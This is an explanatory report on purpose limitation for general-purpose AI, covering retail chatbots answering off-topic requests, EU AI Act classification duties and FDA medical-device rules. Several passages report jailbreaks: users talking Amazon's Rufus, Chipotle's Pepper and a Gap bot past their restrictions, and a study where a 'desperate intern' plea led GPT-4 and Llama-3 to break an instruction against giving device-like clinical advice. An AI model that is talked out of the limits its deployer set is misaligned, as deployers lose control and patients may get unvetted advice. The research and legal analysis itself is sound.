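# Purpose limitation for general-purpose AI systems

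## What does it mean to limit an AI system to a purpose, and why is that hard for a general-purpose one?

Purpose limitation for an AI system means deciding what the system is for, then judging it and usually restricting it by that decision. Regulators rely heavily on this idea. In the European Union, a program that screens job applicants is subject to duties that a program that recommends films is not, because those duties depend on how a program is used, regardless of its code. Companies also rely on the idea when they put a chatbot on a website to answer only questions about deliveries.

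Purpose limitation developed around products that did one thing. Many chatbots now run on a general-purpose model, a trained model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The same model may power a shop assistant, a medical tool and a toy, so a chatbot's stated job can be a small part of what it can do. In the spring of 2026, users drew public attention to this gap by asking two American companies' chatbots to write code.

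### Pepper and Rufus

The restaurant chain Chipotle launched Pepper, a Facebook Messenger bot, in June 2020. Marketing Dive described it at the time as a "concierge bot" that found the nearest restaurant, took an order and handled the payment. Its job later widened, and Fortune's *How Chipotle uses the cloud to stay on top* (2025) described a chatbot that answers guests' questions in real time.

In March 2026 Nishant Hooda, chief executive of the software company Docket, published a LinkedIn post that appeared to show Pepper, Chipotle's customer service chatbot, answering coding questions. Accounts conflict over whether Pepper could do this. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treated the post as genuine and reported that Chipotle had since fixed the fault. Two weeks later, CIO.com's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*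 (2026) quoted a Chipotle spokeswoman who called the post "Photoshopped". She wrote that Pepper neither uses generative AI nor can code, but did not reply when asked what it does use. In June, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that Pepper had written code, that a technologist named Rob Dezendorf had built a coding tool on top of it, and that Chipotle had changed the product to block the tool. Gizmodo's account could be true even if the original post was fake, but if it is true, the spokeswoman's claim that Pepper cannot code was wrong.

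The evidence on Amazon is firmer. Amazon describes Rufus, which it renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, as an assistant that makes shopping faster and easier through product information and recommendations. In early March an X user posted its answer to a technical question about robot sensors. Other people shared a short program and a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese that it had written, and CIO.com reproduced similar results. *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*, a Tom's Hardware article, describes a less successful attempt (jailbreaking a chatbot means talking it past its restrictions). Rufus explained the differences between two families of processor on the first try, but it stopped partway through an answer about whether the AI bubble would burst and gave nothing useful after that.

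Lawyers who spoke to Gizmodo mostly doubted that anyone had committed a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, prohibits unauthorised access to protected computers, and these chatbots are free and open to the public. Joseph DeMarco, a digital privacy and cybercrime attorney, compared the practice to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco. Chipotle has a better argument under contract law. Its terms of use forbid people to alter its services except as reasonably necessary to use them "for their intended purpose", which plainly does not include coding. But a law professor at Baruch College pointed out that damages would be hard to quantify when the service is free and the company's costs have barely changed. She saw more legal danger in Dezendorf's open invitation to do the same to other retailers' chatbots, because it helps to prove intent. Chipotle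 had not sued by early June, so no court had tested these opinions.

The sums involved were probably modest, although people in the industry disagree, and the three quoted here offered no measurements. Suppliers typically charge for AI models by the token, a fragment of text. Nik Kale, a security specialist interviewed by CIO.com, put an ordinary "where's my order?" exchange at 200 to 300 tokens and a coding request at more than 2,000. If a coding request costs ten times as much, five such conversations in every hundred would make up about a third of the bill. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner was unworried, since most large organisations either pay a flat rate or run their own models. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group wondered why anybody would bother when ChatGPT has a free tier.

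### Purpose, capability and behaviour

Rufus's stated purpose, its capabilities and its behaviour are easily confused. Amazon says Rufus is for shopping, but it can also help with programming, cooking and some electrical engineering. In one reporter's session, its behaviour varied from one request to the next.

Each of these needs its own kind of evidence. Anybody can read the stated purpose on Amazon's website, and a log of requests and replies records behaviour. Capability is harder to establish. One good answer proves that Rufus can explain processor design, but a refusal does not prove that it cannot. The later requests from Tom's Hardware most likely failed because some restriction caught them, and nothing suggests that the underlying model had lost any knowledge. Testers therefore have to deliberately bring out a system's best performance, which the field calls elicitation, or they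 may mistake a failed test for inability.

An out-of-scope capability is something the deployed system can do that its purpose does not need. Writing Python is clearly out of scope for a bot that takes burrito orders, but many other cases are less clear. A reader of the Tom's Hardware article objected that a question comparing two types of processor suits a shopping assistant perfectly well. That is reasonable, since people do buy computers, but Amazon also sells spaghetti, so the same reasoning would allow questions about spaghetti. Somebody has to decide which questions count as shopping, and a phrase like "make shopping faster and easier" is too vague to settle that.

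A chatbot can stray from its purpose even when no user is trying to make it. CX Foundation recounts how Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began telling customers about its "mother" in February 2026 without any prompting. Woolworths blamed scripting that people had added to make Olive more personable, and removed it. A chatbot that stays on topic can still cause harm. Air Canada lost in small claims court after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that was no longer available. A limit on purpose would not have prevented this, because the chatbot made the error while doing its stated job.

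### From the model to the shop's website

Amazon lists Claude Sonnet among the models used in Rufus, the assistant on its shopping website. Anthropic is the model developer because it trained Claude Sonnet, first on an enormous body of text and then on examples of following instructions and answering well. The resulting model is a very large set of numbers that a computer runs to turn one piece of text into another, and it is not specific to shopping.

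Amazon gets access to Claude through Bedrock, its service for building software with AI models, and connects it to the product catalogue, customer reviews and shoppers' answers to one another's questions. A company like this normally also writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. It may add filters that check questions or answers, and permissions that determine which tools the model can use, such as a product search. The scaffold is everything around the model that directs or restricts it. The system, in this case Rufus, is the model together with the software, instructions, data and tools through which people use it.

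Amazon is the provider of Rufus because it put Rufus on the market under its own name, and the deployer because it offers Rufus to its own customers. It is also the model developer for part of the product, because Rufus draws on Nova, a model that Amazon trained.

In other cases, different companies hold these roles. The Information reported that Sierra, a startup whose software powered a chatbot on the clothing retailer Gap's website, apologised to Gap after a "bad actor" persuaded the bot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Shoppers saw Gap's name, but Gap depended on Sierra's software to keep the conversation to clothes. If Sierra builds on another company's model, as such firms commonly do, it depended in turn on that company's training.

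A model developer can test a model at length without knowing which shops will use it, and a retailer that knows its customers may know almost nothing about the model. Outsiders often lack both kinds of knowledge. Tom's Hardware found people disagreeing about whether Amazon's Rufus ran on Claude or Nova, and Chipotle would not say what its assistant Pepper runs on.

The division matters because the limits on a retail chatbot are mostly in the scaffold, which the provider or deployer controls. Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research, advised companies in CX Foundation to "enforce scope at the product level, not just in the prompt". A system prompt that describes a helpful shop assistant doesn't remove the model's other abilities. Researchers have measured how often such instructions fail, and the rates vary a good deal with the type of restriction.

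### Why purpose used to be enough

Regulators had good reason to start from purpose. Take a program that scores loan applications. It receives an applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and it returns a number. Nobody can ask it for a recipe, because it has no way to accept the question. An argument from purpose to safety then works in three steps:

1. The program can do little beyond what its maker sells it to do.
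2. Tests of the stated use therefore exercise nearly everything it can do.
3. Good results on those tests therefore cover most of the risk.

Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, argue that the drafters of the EU's AI Act had software of this sort in mind. They were writing about a draft of the Act, but the later changes do not affect their account of where its approach came from. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts and probation officers used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. It was mostly a regression (a formula fitted to past cases) with five or six inputs, such as age at first arrest.

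COMPAS did harm. ProPublica reported in 2016 that it was biased against Black defendants, and Boine and Rolnick note that it wrongly rated them as likely reoffenders more often than comparable white defendants. Some judges also mistook a statistic about groups for a scientific prediction about the individual defendant. But the bias occurred within the tool's stated use, so testing that use could reveal it. A careful developer could also have documented in advance the kind of mistake the judges made.

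Step 1 is false for a general-purpose model, so the conclusions in steps 2 and 3 are no longer supported. Amazon could test Rufus on a million product questions and learn a great deal about its recommendations, but almost nothing about whether it gives medical advice or how good that advice is.

A system's stated purpose has also become weaker evidence of what the system can do. To turn a loan scorer into a program that reads X-rays, engineers would have to start again with different data, so the stated purpose was a good guide to what they had built. Turning a general-purpose model from a shop assistant into a homework tutor may take only a new paragraph in the system prompt, so the stated purpose mainly shows what the company plans to sell. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research complained to CIO.com about companies "deploying general-purpose inference systems under the label of customer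 service".

Boine and Rolnick describe the extreme case, a model with no intended purpose at all. Their example is GPT-3, a language model released in June 2020, four months after the European Commission published its plan to sort AI applications by sector and intended use. Rufus presents a different difficulty. Amazon states its purpose plainly, but that purpose describes very little of what the system can do.

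A company could restore the old link by using a narrower model. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester recommended this to CIO.com, suggesting small language models that each cover one subject, such as a food company's ingredients, though she also called it the most expensive option. Besides, companies are often paying for breadth. *This problem might not need a solution*, a 2026 Computerworld column, gives the hypothetical example of a customer who has booked a restaurant table for twelve, seven of them with dietary restrictions, and asks the chatbot to check every dish on the menu against a pasted list. Only a system that can read, compare and reason over unfamiliar text can do that, and a system that general may well write code too. The column recommends tolerating a few stray coding requests in exchange for better service. This seems right for Fibonacci numbers and recipes, but it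 is much less persuasive where a wrong answer could hurt somebody.

### Two rules with one name

"Purpose limitation" has an older and more precise meaning in data protection law, where it restricts what people do with information about other people. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later process the data in ways incompatible with those purposes.

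Product safety law has a separate practice in which a manufacturer states what a product is for, and assessors judge whether it is safe when people use it that way. Boine and Rolnick trace the AI Act's reliance on purpose to this tradition.

Either limit can be met without the other. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot discusses only lunch, while the restaurant searches order histories to guess which customers are diabetic and sells the list to advertisers. The chatbot has kept to its purpose as a product, but the restaurant has a serious data protection problem. A chatbot that writes Python for a stranger may involve no personal data and still be doing something that no assessor examined. Neither rule by itself stops a chatbot from answering a question, so somebody has to change the scaffold or the model to do that.

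In product regulation, the central term is "intended purpose", meaning the use a provider states for a system. EU regulators judge it from the instructions, marketing and technical documents together, so a company takes a legal risk if it advertises a use and disclaims it in the manual. American medical-device law uses a similar term, "intended use". Either test is harder to apply than its definition suggests when a system has hundreds of possible uses.

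Since people do not always follow instructions, the AI Act pairs intended purpose with reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An everyday example is standing on a chair to change a light bulb. By 2026, retailers had good reason to expect off-topic requests. CX Foundation lists a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for one dollar in December 2023, and a chatbot run by the delivery firm DPD that swore at a customer the following month and wrote a poem about how bad the company was.

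However, how much a provider can foresee depends on how specific the forecast has to be. The Information found that the chatbot of Glean, a company that sells AI search software, would advise on how much vodka to buy for a party of twenty and then give medical and legal advice about a guest who got hurt there. The chatbot of AutoRabit, which helps developers manage their code, suggested that first-time users of psilocybin mushrooms take a smaller dose. Anybody could have predicted that visitors would ask about things other than software. It is harder to predict a specific topic such as psilocybin, but a safety assessor needs that level of detail to know which answers to test.

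## How does the EU AI Act decide the purpose of a system that can do many things?

Apart from its bans, the EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and a system usually becomes high-risk because of its intended purpose. That purpose is easy to identify for a program that only scores loan applications, but much harder for an office assistant that drafts emails, summarises contracts and compares CVs. Some of those jobs may be high-risk, and the supplier may never have said which ones it intended. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, propose that if a supplier presents a system as suitable for more or less anything, the system's purpose includes high-risk uses. Lawyers and the software industry have been arguing about this proposal since.

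### What the provider has written down

Article 3(12) of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, defines a system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use, by what the provider says in its instructions, sales and promotional material, statements and technical documentation. That list does not include the customer's plans or the system's capabilities.

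For example, if a shopper got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to rank CVs, it would still legally be a shopping assistant, as long as Amazon had not offered it for recruitment in anything it published.

What the shopper did may count as reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 3(13) defines separately. This concept applies mainly after classification, when the provider of a high-risk system has to consider foreseeable misuse in managing risks. Neither definition makes foreseeable misuse a reason to classify a system as high-risk, and much of the dispute over the Commission's draft concerns this point.

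### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page in its online guide to the Act, sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. One is based on product safety law. It applies if the system is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or is such a product itself, and if an outside body must assess the product before sale. Those laws cover lifts, toys and medical devices, among other things.

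*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The definition now excludes software that only adds convenience or helps users and has no bearing on safety, such as a chatbot in a lift that recommends restaurants. Software that decides when the lift doors may close is still a safety component. The regulation also kept a test that does not depend on purpose, under which a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its maker calls it.

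The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, credit and biometric identification. An office assistant is far more likely to come under the Act this way. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. Annex III can apply even if the system involves no regulated product and its failure would not endanger anyone's health, so its application depends almost entirely on what the provider intends the system to be used for.

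### The exemption for minor tasks

Some software in these areas does very little. Article 6(3) therefore exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions, which in a recruitment department might look like this:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing applications by job number.
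- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of an interviewer's notes.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. It might flag that one manager marks candidates more harshly than last year.
- It prepares material for an assessment, for instance by converting CVs to a single format.

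The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate them automatically. Ranking applicants on their CVs is almost certainly profiling, so a provider of ranking software cannot claim the exemption on the grounds that a human makes the final choice.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database, and show the reasoning to authorities on request. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept these duties.

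A general office assistant fits the exemption badly, even when nobody uses it for ranking, because each of the four conditions depends on what the provider intends the system to do. A company that advertises an assistant for every job in the office can hardly describe it as intended for a narrow procedural task.

### The Commission's draft answer

Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain this in guidelines with practical examples. It published a draft on 19 May, more than three months late. Paragraphs 11 to 14 of the draft cover how to establish a system's purpose.

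In paragraph 11, the Commission asks providers to describe a system's functions and intended use without ambiguity. A provider that intends the system for several contexts should describe each one, so that an authority can tell whether any of them is high-risk.

Paragraph 12 is about systems with several purposes and general-purpose systems. An authority would read the provider's materials together, and the Commission's list of materials is longer than the one in Article 3(12), because it adds contracts, terms of service and usage policies. The reasoning then goes as follows:

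1. The materials present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions".
2. They do not consistently limit how people may apply it, or exclude high-risk uses.
3. The intended purpose therefore includes high-risk uses, and the system is high-risk.

The Commission considers this conclusion especially apt when the system is capable of high-risk uses that the provider could reasonably foresee. It also says that terms of service that rule out high-risk uses will not help a provider whose examples, product positioning or general presentation promote them. Limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

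A system's capabilities, which Article 3(12) leaves out, therefore matter when a supplier describes its product broadly. If a supplier sold an assistant "for any task", authorities would ask which tasks it can actually perform. Amazon would be safe with Rufus, because a shopping assistant has a limited application.

Under paragraph 13, providers classify their own systems, and market surveillance authorities (the public bodies that police products on sale) supervise the providers. Paragraph 14 warns everyone else in the supply chain that they can become providers under Article 25.

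None of this is binding. The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, points out that authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it will need to document sound reasons for doing so.

The draft guidelines may also change. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, but no official announcement of that date could be found. By early December, there was no sign of the final version or of the separate guidelines on Article 25 that the Commission promised in a footnote to the draft.

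### How a customer becomes a provider

The Act assigns most duties for a high-risk system to its provider. The customer that uses the system at work is a deployer and has a shorter list. Article 25(1) moves a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party onto the longer list in three situations. The European Commission's *Article 25*, from the same online guide, gives them as follows:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may allocate the duties differently.
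- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Substantial modification is the easier idea to apply, because the changed system can be compared with what the original assessment covered. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that buys software for screening applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The vendor has put it through a conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The retailer then feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, uses the software to decide promotions, and adds analysis of candidates' videos. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification.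 Schnurr treats smaller changes as debatable, such as screening for every job the retailer advertises, retraining the software on the past year's applications, or lowering the cut-off for the shortlist.

A general office assistant that was never high-risk has no such file. The only baseline is the supplier's description of its purpose, which may be as vague as "helps your team get more done".

Schnurr finds a clear case of changed purpose when a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool around it. The tool inserts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Although the company has not altered the chat system technically, it is the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a new and high-risk purpose.

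In another of Schnurr's cases, a company gives a general assistant to all its staff. Its recruiters go on ranking candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. A university raises the same difficulty: lecturers use an assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then mark the students' papers themselves. Schnurr thinks it unclear whether either organisation has changed the system's purpose. If the threshold is low, a great many ordinary users of chatbots will become providers of high-risk systems, which Schnurr regards as contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. (Schnurr wrote for the think tank CERRE, in a series that received support or input from Microsoft, which sells such assistants, as well as Apple and Booking.com.)

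The Act's wording makes it unnecessarily hard to tell whether a customer has misused a system or changed its intended purpose. Only the provider's materials can establish that purpose, so it seems odd that a customer could change it just by using the system differently. Ranking job applicants with an assistant whose provider forbids it also fits the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse almost exactly. Neither definition contains a test for telling misuse from a change of purpose, yet the distinction determines whether an employer has only ignored the instructions or has taken on the duties of a provider.

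One sensible way to distinguish a new purpose from misuse would be to ask whether the organisation has adopted the use. A ranking prompt that the head of HR circulates to the whole team looks like a new purpose, while a single recruiter pasting in a few CVs once looks more like misuse. No authority has endorsed this distinction, and the Article 25 guidelines are the obvious place to settle it.

The rule is even harder to apply to agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Schnurr describes a supplier that adds planning and the use of outside tools to a general-purpose system already connected to a company's records. If someone tells this system to clear the hiring backlog, it might rank the applicants on its own initiative. Nobody would have chosen that new purpose, but Article 25(1)(c) was written for a company that chooses one.

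### One office assistant, sold three ways

Suppose a haulage firm licenses a general office assistant. As a matter of policy, its HR team gives the assistant 200 applications for a depot manager's job, asks for a ranking, and interviews the top eight. Suppose too that the high-risk rules already apply and that the Commission has adopted its draft unchanged. Who has which duties then depends on how the supplier sold the assistant.

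| The supplier's presentation | Who has the provider's duties for the ranking | The haulage firm's position |
|---|---|---|
| For any office task, with no exclusions | The supplier | Deployer |
| Recruitment and other high-risk uses excluded everywhere | The haulage firm | Provider and deployer |
| Recruitment excluded in the terms but shown in a sales demonstration | Probably the supplier | Probably deployer only |

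The provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, govern the data used to train and test it, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. It also needs a quality management system, and it must complete the conformity assessment before the system goes on sale or into use. A deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs, and tell applicants that it is in use.

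**The supplier advertises it for everything.** Ranking applicants was within the assistant's purpose from the start, so the haulage firm has not changed that purpose and Article 25(1)(c) does not apply to it. The supplier has the provider's duties, which cover marking exams and assessing borrowers as well as recruitment, because it advertised the assistant for any task. On a literal reading, every other customer would also be the deployer of a high-risk system, even a dentist who uses the assistant only to write letters. The haulage firm would still become a provider if it renamed the assistant and put its own logo on it, unless a contract allocated the duties otherwise.

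**The supplier excludes recruitment consistently**, on its website and in the manual, the contract and the technical documents. It also excludes the other uses in Annex III, since any of them could make the assistant high-risk. In this case, the haulage firm has given the assistant a high-risk purpose and is the provider of the resulting system. It has to assess and document software that it did not build and cannot inspect.

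Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, normally requires the supplier, as the original provider, to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider technical access for testing. This duty does not apply here because the supplier has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The firm might instead rely on Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement about information and assistance between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and which has no matching exception. How the two provisions interact is uncertain. The firm would probably do better to stop, or to buy recruitment software from a company that has already done the assessment.

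**The terms exclude recruitment, but the salesperson demonstrates it.** In the meeting that won the contract, the supplier's representative uploaded twenty sample CVs and had the assistant rank them. Article 3(12) covers sales materials and statements, and the Commission says in paragraph 12 that merely excluding a use is not enough if the provider's examples promote it. So the supplier is probably the provider, and the haulage firm a deployer.

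This is only probable, because the draft refers to the provider's overall presentation. An authority might treat a demonstration that the supplier gives to every prospective customer very differently from one salesperson's improvisation. The firm would also have to prove what happened, which is easier with a recording or a slide than with someone's memory. If the authority sided with the supplier, the firm would be the provider. It could then argue that the supplier, having demonstrated the system for recruitment, had not *clearly* ruled out that use and so still owed the firm documentation and testing access.

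### The dispute over the draft

Before the draft appeared, lawyers could plausibly say that the user sets the purpose of a general-purpose system. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, an article from the regulatory news service MLex, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance distinguished designing a system for a high-risk use from merely not preventing that use. On this view, if the supplier merely doesn't prevent a high-risk use, the customer who chooses it should carry most of the duties. The article says regulators would likely reply that a supplier whose usage policy permits a high-risk use has knowingly accepted it as a function of the product.

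The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks the draft largely preserves the idea that whoever determines and directs a high-risk use bears the burden. But it thinks paragraph 12 complicates this idea by effectively creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, reaches the same conclusion and notes that it contradicts assumptions some companies had made about general-purpose assistants.

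BSA, a software industry trade group, wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses. It argues that classification should follow intended purpose rather than what other companies later do with a product. The text of the Act gives this some support. Foreseeability is part of the Act's definition of misuse, and misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, as the Commission itself notes in paragraph 10. Legislators also wrote foreseeability expressly into the ban they added in 2026 on AI tools for making non-consensual intimate images, which shows that they can make it count when they want to.

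However, the deletion would achieve less than BSA seems to expect, because an assistant sold for every purpose would remain high-risk. The presumption comes from the preceding sentence and depends on the supplier presenting the system broadly, without consistent limits. Foreseeable use only strengthens the case against a supplier that has already met those conditions.

The presumption is easier to defend for some products than for others. A provider that advertises help with "any task your business has" has, on an ordinary reading, specified recruitment as a use. That is harder to say of a provider that lists only email, spreadsheets and meeting notes. Article 3(12) refers to a use "as specified" by the provider, which makes it awkward to infer a purpose the provider never mentioned. The Commission could help by saying how broad a description must be for the presumption to apply.

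Other critics worry that suppliers can avoid the presumption too easily. CEE Legal Matters reported that some suppliers had already added terms forbidding high-risk use. Under the draft, they would also need to make the rest of their materials consistent with those terms, which a competent legal department could do. The supplier would then have no provider duties for recruitment. If a customer's employees used the assistant for recruitment anyway, the customer would become the provider.

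Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called Article 25's rule a "massive time bomb" for this reason. In the article's example, Microsoft forbids the use of Copilot for filtering job applications, but one employee of a customer does it anyway. The customer might become a provider without its managers knowing. They might find out only when a rejected applicant demands the personal data behind the decision and learns that an AI system was involved. Victoria Hordern of Taylor Wessing said that companies were trying to prevent this with policies and training.

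Civil society groups have asked for clarity on the same point. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, wants the guidelines to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes on a provider's responsibilities. CDT Europe also wants the guidelines to interpret several high-risk categories more broadly than the Commission proposes.

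The complaint about shifted duties looks more serious than the one about the presumption. A supplier that dislikes the presumption can limit its claims, but an employer has no comparable way to learn about a model that somebody else trained. Most suppliers of general assistants will probably exclude high-risk uses, while a few sell recruitment as a separate, properly assessed product. Savova and Hordern both expected something similar, with customers comparing permitted uses as well as performance. That outcome would be reasonable if customers kept to the exclusions.

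CEE Legal Matters asks what happens if OpenAI forbids all but a few valuable clients to screen CVs with ChatGPT. One could say that those clients have a different system with a different purpose, even if the model is identical. This seems fairer than making every ChatGPT customer the deployer of a high-risk system, but the draft's general principles do not settle the question.

### What the postponement changes

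None of this leads to fines yet, because the European Union's amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules from their original dates in August 2026 and August 2027. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products that Annex I covers. Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so an employer that ranks applicants with an office assistant cannot become a provider of a high-risk recruitment system under it until December 2027. Data protection and discrimination law already apply to that employer.

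The legislators blamed missing technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A company that follows harmonised standards, once the EU has officially published them, is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had produced one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

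Some systems will stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the rules apply to a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If even one unit was on the market or in service by then, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Recruitment software that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the rules for years if its maker doesn't change the design. But systems built on general-purpose models rarely stay unchanged for long, and replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change. Public authorities that use high-risk systems intended for public bodies, such as a city council that ranks applicants with one, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

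Once the rules apply, a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller companies. The 2026 amendments extend the same fines to suppliers that fail to cooperate under Article 25(2) or to make the agreement required by Article 25(4). Under the amendments, the AI Office, a body within the Commission, will generally supervise a system when the same corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model, while national authorities will handle most others. If a haulage firm becomes the provider of a recruitment system built on another company's model, the firm's national authority will probably supervise the system.

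## How do medical-device regulators draw the line around a chatbot's intended use?

Under the EU AI Act, authorities determine a system's purpose from what its provider has published. American medical-device law also starts from the maker's claims, but it lets the regulator consider how the product works and how customers are known to use it. This matters for general-purpose chatbots that answer health questions, because they usually carry a notice saying they are not for clinical decisions. If that notice were enough to determine their intended use, almost none would be medical devices.

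### What makes software a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if it is "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease, or in its cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. The definition covers software, and a single function with a medical purpose can bring a product under the FDA's authority even if its other functions, such as counting steps, are not medical.

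The FDA can look beyond a maker's own statements when it decides what a product is intended for. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile explain in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that, besides promotional material, the FDA may consult "any other relevant source," including the product's design, the circumstances in which the company distributes it, and knowledge of how customers actually use it. Suppose a company sells an app that takes photographs of moles and returns a cancer risk, with a disclaimer that it is for entertainment. The design would be much stronger evidence of the app's intended use than the disclaimer.

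For wellness products, a company's claims can still decide whether a feature is regulated as a medical device. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026), a law firm's summary of new FDA guidance, says that companies can add AI-generated insights to a wellness product if their marketing and labelling stay within general wellness. Any claim about diagnosis, treatment or disease, even an implied one, makes the product a device. Orrick gives the example of the wristband company WHOOP, which ran into trouble in 2025 over a blood pressure feature that the FDA had not cleared. Under the 2026 guidance, a feature like that can count as wellness if the company makes no medical claims for it.

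### The exemption for clinical decision support

In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress removed some software for clinicians from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. The software has to meet all four of these conditions:

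- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns of repeated measurements. One blood glucose result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is not.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, clinical guidelines or published studies.
- It supports a health care professional's judgement, and does not replace or direct it.
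- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that issues a specific diagnosis or treatment directive fails the third condition. However, the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the conditions. For example, a program could suggest a single antibiotic to a doctor based on the patient's symptoms and recent hospital stays.

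Software meant for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption. A program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours remains a device, while one that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack for a doctor to consider can qualify for the new leniency. The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the basis of a recommendation. It also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure.

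The exemption covers only software for professionals, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot for the public. Decision support for patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, although under other policies the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some lower-risk software.

The fourth condition is difficult for a company that builds a tool for doctors on another company's model. The FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language how the algorithm was developed and validated, what data it relied on, and how it performed in clinical studies. A company that licenses a general-purpose model may know little about its training data. The guidance allows other approaches, so a tool that linked each suggestion to a passage in a clinical guideline might still qualify. But the company would also have to keep the tool from giving answers that the exemption does not cover, even though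 a doctor can type anything into it.

### Telling a model to stay within the exemption

The obvious way to keep a chatbot within its intended use is to tell it the rules. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tried this with the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They began every conversation by telling the model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that it had no FDA authorisation, and that it could support a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it. They also told it that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

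The researchers then sent each model three requests. The first was about preventive care for a hypothetical patient. The second was about an emergency suited to the clinic: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. The third was a plea they called the "desperate intern" jailbreak, in which the user claims to be an intern who doesn't know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, which gave 25 replies per model to each request. The table shows the share of final replies that contained device-like advice.

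| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 36% |

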